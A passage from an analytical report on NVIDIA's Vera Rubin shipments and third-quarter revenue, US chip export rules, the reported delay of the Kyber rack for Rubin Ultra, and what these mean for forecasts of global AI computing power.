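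NVIDIA could still have slipped several weeks behind its internal schedule without missing any public date, because "the second half of 2026" covers six months. The reports may also have stemmed from a real problem, since the memory makers had trouble with HBM4. To protect its shipping date, NVIDIA may have accepted slower memory than it announced in January.

### The August forecast and the first $20 billion

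In late August, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Vera Rubin would make up about 20 percent of data-center revenue in the fiscal third quarter, which ended on October 25. She did not give a dollar figure. Tom's Hardware calculated the widely quoted $20 billion by assuming that data centers would bring in 92 percent of NVIDIA's forecast total revenue of $108 billion, then taking a fifth of that. By the time Kress gave her forecast, about a third of the quarter had passed and NVIDIA had orders from every major cloud company.

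Kress presented the results on November 17 as interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned five days earlier. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue and announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". On the earnings call, Kress said the Rubin platform had brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, according to a Chinese translation published by the financial site 东方财富网, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives the same rounded figure.

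That is about 19 percent of data-center revenue, just under Kress's forecast. The share was lower because the rest of the business did better than expected, not because Vera Rubin revenue fell short. Tom's Hardware's method implied about $99 billion of data-center revenue, so nearly all of the $8 billion above that came from older products.

Compared with the previous quarter, though, Vera Rubin supplied almost all of the growth. Data-center revenue rose 21 percent, or about $19 billion, which is roughly what Vera Rubin brought in. Sales of everything else stayed at about $88 billion. Customers were evidently still buying Blackwell systems in large numbers.

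Kress attributed the $20 billion to the "Rubin platform", which includes CPUs, network cards and switches as well as GPUs, and did not break it down. NVIDIA also did not give the number of racks or an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). If a rack cost $4 million, $20 billion would buy 5,000 racks with 360,000 GPUs. At $5 million, it would buy 4,000 racks with 288,000 GPUs. These prices are illustrative, and both counts would be too high if part of the money came from CPUs or network equipment that NVIDIA sold separately.

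The revenue also doesn't show how many racks were running by the end of October. Kress said in August that the orders came from server makers as well as cloud companies. NVIDIA can count a sale to a server maker as revenue before the parts are assembled into a rack and installed in a data center.

NVIDIA calls this the fastest product ramp in its history. That is easy to believe for revenue but not necessarily true for the number of GPUs delivered, because Ibarra and colleagues estimate that each Rubin GPU costs about 50 percent more to own than a Blackwell Ultra GPU.

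### The first customers

By mid-November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to the copy of NVIDIA's results in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). NVIDIA expected SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI business, to follow soon. Oracle and Google had made their Vera Rubin systems generally available, Google's under the name A5X. General availability is the strongest evidence that customers had accepted the racks, since a cloud company would be unlikely to offer its clients a machine it had not finished testing.

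All five companies were among the eight that NVIDIA had listed in January as the first clouds due to deploy Vera Rubin in 2026. NVIDIA did not name the other three, Amazon Web Services, Lambda and Nscale, in November. This does not prove that they were late, because NVIDIA was giving examples and the year was not over.

NVIDIA's revenue from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud operators, rose 23 percent from the previous quarter to $60 billion. Kress attributed this to both Vera Rubin and continued demand for Blackwell. Revenue from other AI clouds, industry and enterprises also rose, by 18 percent to $47 billion. According to 东方财富网, she attributed that growth mainly to deliveries of Vera Rubin to leading "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, and to AI laboratories that had started building their own data centers. Some laboratories, including Anthropic, use Vera Rubin through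 cloud providers.

Grace Blackwell took hyperscalers twice as long to put "into production" as Vera Rubin, which they had working in roughly a month, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Here "production" means customers running real work on the racks, not NVIDIA making them.

The improvement is plausible because operators already knew the Oberon rack from Blackwell and the new trays have no internal cables. Blackwell is also an easy baseline to beat, because it was NVIDIA's first generation of 72-GPU racks. It is less clear how well the one-month figure applies to other buyers. The figure depends on whether the month is measured from when a rack arrives or from when it is first switched on, and on how much work the rack must be doing by the end. Hyperscalers also have far more engineers for the job than most companies.

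### The outlook for the next quarter

NVIDIA expects revenue of $130 billion in the fiscal fourth quarter, plus or minus 3 percent. That is 12 percent more than in the third quarter, but the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Average weekly revenue would grow from $8.9 billion to about $9.3 billion, or only about 4 percent, much less than the 20 percent quarterly growth NVIDIA had just reported.

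NVIDIA also forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, would fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. Kress described this as the low point and expected 72 to 73 percent in the following fiscal year. Blackwood links margins to the move to complete racks, which combine NVIDIA's processors with memory and other components that have different costs.

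None of this suggests that NVIDIA expects demand to weaken. It raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, from 70 percent to about 75 percent. Kress said the forecast accounted for how much customers wanted to buy, whether they could raise the money, and whether their data centers would be ready.

### Export rules and China

NVIDIA cannot count on selling Rubin in China. Its fourth-quarter outlook assumes no revenue there from data-center computing products. Chinese companies could not legally buy NVIDIA's most advanced processors but could rent time on them in data centers abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

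The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on November 16, the day before NVIDIA's results, with a new rule restricting the supply of advanced AI chips to overseas data centers. The rule aims to stop companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from using the chips to train advanced models. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on to other countries.

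The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It covers advanced AI chips, almost certainly including Rubin, NVIDIA's most powerful GPU. NVIDIA already could not sell Rubin directly to China. Under the rule, a cloud company abroad can no longer freely buy Rubin racks to rent to Chinese AI developers, and a buyer in one of the five listed countries needs a license even if it has no Chinese customers.

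This could reduce sales that NVIDIA would not have recorded as Chinese, so the zero in its outlook does not capture the whole effect. The effect on the fourth quarter is probably small, because companies with sales already under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses, and the quarter ends on January 31.

Enforcement may matter as much as the rule itself. US policymakers are looking into Megaspeed, which reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of AI chips from NVIDIA. Some of those chips may have ended up in China. On the day of the results, NVIDIA said its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

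## Rubin Ultra, the reported rack delay and forecasts of AI computing power

NVIDIA plans to release a chip, Rubin Ultra, and a new rack, Kyber, in 2027. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028, but NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact. Rubin Ultra could still arrive on time, because it also fits the older Oberon rack. A delay to Kyber would make the largest models more expensive to run, but would affect the world's total computing power much less.

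### The design NVIDIA showed

The Rubin Ultra package that Huang presented in March 2025 had four dies and 1 terabyte of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. According to Data Center Dynamics, a 144-package Kyber rack has 4.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 32 TB/s per package, and uses 600 kilowatts, roughly three times as much as a Vera Rubin rack.

NVIDIA showed a revised Kyber at GTC 2026. The 2025 prototype had 72 compute blades with two packages each. The revised version had 36 blades, each with four packages and two Vera CPUs, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. Both versions had 144 packages in total.

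NVIDIA did not repeat the 600-kilowatt figure in 2026, but the number of packages in the rack had not changed, so there was little reason to expect it to need only half the power. One supplier at the show also displayed a power cabinet with seven 110-kilowatt units, enough for a 600-kilowatt rack even with one unit as a spare. Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, thought the new rack had lost half its GPU density and wondered whether it would need only 300 kilowatts.

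The NVLink bandwidth does seem to have fallen. NVIDIA announced 1.5 petabytes per second for the rack in 2025, but the per-GPU figure from Patel and colleagues works out to about 0.52 petabytes per second for the rack, counting both directions. Their per-GPU figure is the same as the bandwidth per package NVIDIA originally announced for Rubin. But they based their description on prototypes and expected NVIDIA to redo the design for Rubin Ultra.

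### How the midplane works, and why it is hard to make

In an Oberon rack, the compute trays lie flat and copper cables at the back connect them to the switches. In a Kyber rack, the compute blades stand upright at the front and the switch blades stand upright at the back. Both kinds of blade plug into a midplane, a large circuit board between them. Each Kyber rack needs two midplanes, one for each group of 18 compute blades.

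The board has to carry 10,368 lanes, each made of two conductors. Each package has 72 NVLink lanes, and the rack has 72 switch chips with 144 lanes each. This allows one lane from every package to every switch, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. Making the same connections with cables would take more than 20,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Kyber still uses some cables because the switch chips are too far from the midplane for circuit-board wiring to reach them.

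Since every blade connects to every switch, the copper traces between them have to cross. Traces can't cross on the same layer of a circuit board without touching, so the board needs many layers. Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe three 26-layer sections pressed together into a 78-layer board of almost a square meter. The traces are at most 25 micrometers apart, a fraction of the width of a human hair.

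The traces also need nearly constant impedance, the resistance that a fast signal meets. Where impedance changes, part of the signal bounces back and distorts the bits that follow. According to the analyses, the tolerance is 5 percent, which is difficult to hold across such a large, thick board.

One bad layer can ruin a board. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of coming out right and bad layers could not be repaired, only about 46 percent of 78-layer boards would work. The real failure rates are not public, but this compounding is why a manufacturer can build a working prototype and still be unable to make thousands of boards at a reasonable cost. The connectors are another risk. Lockwood counted more than 10,000 pins on each side of a 2025 midplane and worried that some would bend when technicians inserted the blades.

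### The reported slip to 2028

On July 5, 2026, less than four months after Huang showed Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis reported that the rack was more than 12 months late. It blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*).

NVIDIA had also been working on a stopgap called NVL72x2, which would have joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links to form a domain of 144 packages without a midplane. SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA cancelled it after its largest customers objected to the odd design and to the work of operating two racks as one machine. SemiAnalysis also expected the NVL576, the group of eight Oberon racks with optical links, to be delayed or to ship only in small numbers. This was less of a change, since Patel and colleagues had already described the NVL576 in March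 as a low-volume test system.

NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not say whether it meant the original roadmap or one it had already revised. In *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, Li (2026) treated the statement as a denial that Kyber would be late. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Tu (2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan doubted a delay would affect NVIDIA's chips.

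The suppliers' view fits what NVIDIA said in March. Huang told the GTC audience that Oberon would remain available for customers who didn't want to change anything, and that Rubin Ultra was "taping out", meaning the finished design was going to the factory. Patel and colleagues listed both an Oberon and a Kyber version of Rubin Ultra. NVIDIA can therefore sell Rubin Ultra in 2027 and call its roadmap intact even if Kyber does not ship until 2028. The claims conflict only if "our roadmap" included the original date for Kyber.

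NVIDIA's later statements have not settled this. In its November results, NVIDIA quoted Kress as saying that "our roadmap is on track", without mentioning Kyber. After the earnings call, Kerravala summarized the plan as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, which again gives a date for the chip but not for the rack. NVIDIA's December 1 announcement of Kyber Galaxy, a satellite computer built with SpaceX from Vera Rubin hardware, is not evidence that the Kyber rack is ready.

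SemiAnalysis's account is more likely. The firm named a specific part and a specific problem, and NVIDIA did not repeat that Kyber would ship in 2027, which could have ended the argument. Still, the report comes from one firm, and NVIDIA may have made progress on the midplane since July.

### A smaller package?

Tom's Hardware also reported that in late June NVIDIA had replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra with a two-die version because of manufacturing concerns. This would halve the computing power of each package but not necessarily NVIDIA's total output, because the same number of dies would fill twice as many packages.

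A two-die package would suit the Oberon rack better. Kyber allows 600 kilowatts for 144 four-die packages, or about 4.2 kilowatts per package, including a share of the rack's other parts. At that rate, an Oberon rack with 72 four-die packages would need 300 kilowatts, well above the 180 to 227 kilowatts estimated for Vera Rubin. If NVIDIA expected to sell most of its 2027 chips in Oberon racks, it had a good reason to shrink the package. NVIDIA has not confirmed the change, so any forecast for 2027 should allow for both versions.

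### What the delay means for very large models

The rack and the package together determine how much fast memory one NVLink domain has. The figures below assume that a two-die package would have half the memory of a four-die one.

| NVLink domain | Packages | HBM per package | HBM in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon, two dies | 72 | about 0.5 TB | about 36 TB |
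| Rubin Ultra in Oberon, four dies | 72 | about 1 TB | about 72 TB |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, two dies | 144 | about 0.5 TB | about 72 TB |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, four dies | 144 | about 1 TB | about 144 TB |

If Kyber is delayed and the package shrinks, the largest ordinary domain in 2027 will have about 36 terabytes of memory, a quarter of what NVIDIA announced but still 1.7 times what Vera Rubin has.

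A model is cheapest to serve when its weights fit inside one NVLink domain with plenty of memory left for the KV cache. More users can then share each read of the weights, and no traffic has to cross the slower data-center network.

Today's open models need far less memory than a Vera Rubin domain has. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1.5 terabytes in a 4-bit format. At the same rate, a model with 40 trillion parameters would need about 21 terabytes, slightly more than an entire Vera Rubin domain has. A domain with 36 terabytes would hold that model with some room for the cache, and one with 72 terabytes would leave much more room.

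This also affects training, because in reinforcement learning a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. A model that is expensive to run is therefore also expensive to train. If Kyber is late, companies that rely on NVIDIA may wait longer to build models with tens of trillions of parameters. Google is in a different position because its TPUs already work in domains of thousands of chips.

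But a model can be larger than domain memory. Engineers can put different layers of a model in different racks, so that only the intermediate results between layers cross the slow network. This makes each answer slower but can still keep the chips busy. They can also compress the weights. In Rubin's 3-bit format, the 40-trillion-parameter model would shrink to about 16 terabytes and fit into a Vera Rubin rack, possibly with some loss of accuracy. A company also needs enough data and computing power to train such a model, whatever rack it uses.

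### From a roadmap to an amount of computing power

Forecasters convert NVIDIA's roadmap into computing power by estimating how many chips the company will deliver and multiplying by the speed of each. They can estimate the number from reports about suppliers or by dividing revenue by price. They also have to check that there will be enough wafers, packaging, memory and electricity. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC's 3-nanometer production was limiting the supply of AI chips and that HBM was also short.

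Statements about capacity are a poor substitute for sales figures. According to NVIDIA's transcript, Huang said in March that the company's supply chain could make "thousands a week" of the Vera Rubin systems, or several gigawatts a month. At 180 kilowatts per rack, 2 gigawatts a month would be about 2,600 racks a week, or 33,000 a quarter. At $4 million each, those racks would bring in over $130 billion a quarter, more than NVIDIA's data-center business earned in the October quarter.

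At an illustrative price of $4 million to $5 million a rack, Vera Rubin's actual revenue of $20 billion would pay for 288,000 to 360,000 GPUs, which would need 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts. NVIDIA was only starting to ship in that quarter, so output should rise a lot, but a forecaster who treated Huang's capacity figure as deliveries would have overestimated them by a factor of about seven.

The next step is to convert these GPUs into H100-equivalents, which express any chip as a multiple of the H100. The multiple depends on what the forecaster measures.

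| Measure | H100 | Rubin | H100-equivalents per Rubin GPU | H100-equivalents in the $20 billion quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed, dense | 0.99 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 4.0 | 1.2 to 1.5 million |
| FP8 speed, dense | 1.98 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 8.8 | 2.5 to 3.2 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7 | 1.7 to 2.1 million |

The choice of format more than doubles the result, while the uncertainty about price changes it by only a quarter. Either format is valid, since BF16 suits older training methods and FP8 suits much of today's training. Memory bandwidth is the better guide to how fast a chip generates answers.

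Rubin's improvement in computing power per dollar also depends on the format. Blackwell Ultra is worth about 2.5 H100s in both formats, and Ibarra and colleagues estimated that a Rubin GPU costs about 50 percent more to own than a Blackwell Ultra. Rubin therefore provides about 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as Blackwell Ultra in FP8, but hardly any more in BF16.

### Comparison with the AI 2027 forecast

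In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Romeo Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the stock had passed 15 million and was doubling about every seven months. Dean's forecast implied about 18 million by then, so the stock was roughly in line with it or a little below. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, though, the stock would pass 100 million well before the end of 2027.

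NVIDIA's October-quarter revenue allows a rough check of Dean's path, on which the whole world would have added about 6.6 million H100-equivalents in those three months. NVIDIA's data-center revenue excluding Rubin was $88 billion. If all of it came from Blackwell Ultra racks sold at two-thirds of the price of a Rubin rack, those racks would have supplied 4.8 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. Adding Rubin brings the total to between 6 and 9 million.

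This total is probably too high, because some of the $88 billion paid for network equipment that NVIDIA sold separately. But it leaves out Google, Amazon, AMD and every other chip maker. Growth in late 2026 was therefore probably at least as fast as Dean expected, although hardware sold in October may not be running in a data center until months later.

### What a late rack would change

A delay to Kyber should barely affect these totals, because the supply of wafers, memory and power limits how much computing power NVIDIA can sell, and the company can put the same dies into Oberon racks. When SemiAnalysis reported the delay, it still expected NVIDIA's data-center computing revenue in the second half of fiscal 2027 to be 20 percent above Wall Street's forecasts, according to The Next Web. The totals would fall more if customers held back orders to wait for Kyber, or if they had to rework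 buildings designed for 600-kilowatt racks to suit Oberon.

The size of the package could cause a bigger forecasting error. A four-die Rubin Ultra would be equivalent to about 17.5 H100s in FP8, and a two-die version to about half that. Multiplying a forecast of packages by the four-die speed could overestimate Rubin Ultra's contribution twofold if the packages have only two dies. A forecast based on dies avoids this problem, and one based on revenue mostly does, as long as the price per die stays about the same.

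Kyber's delay would mainly affect when AI models trained on it appear. Models trained on new hardware come out long after the first racks are installed. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released the first model trained even partly on that hardware in December 2025, and the first trained fully on it in February 2026, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). Vera Rubin has been quicker to install, so the gap may be shorter this time. If it is not, the first models trained on Kyber racks delivered in 2028 would appear in 2029.
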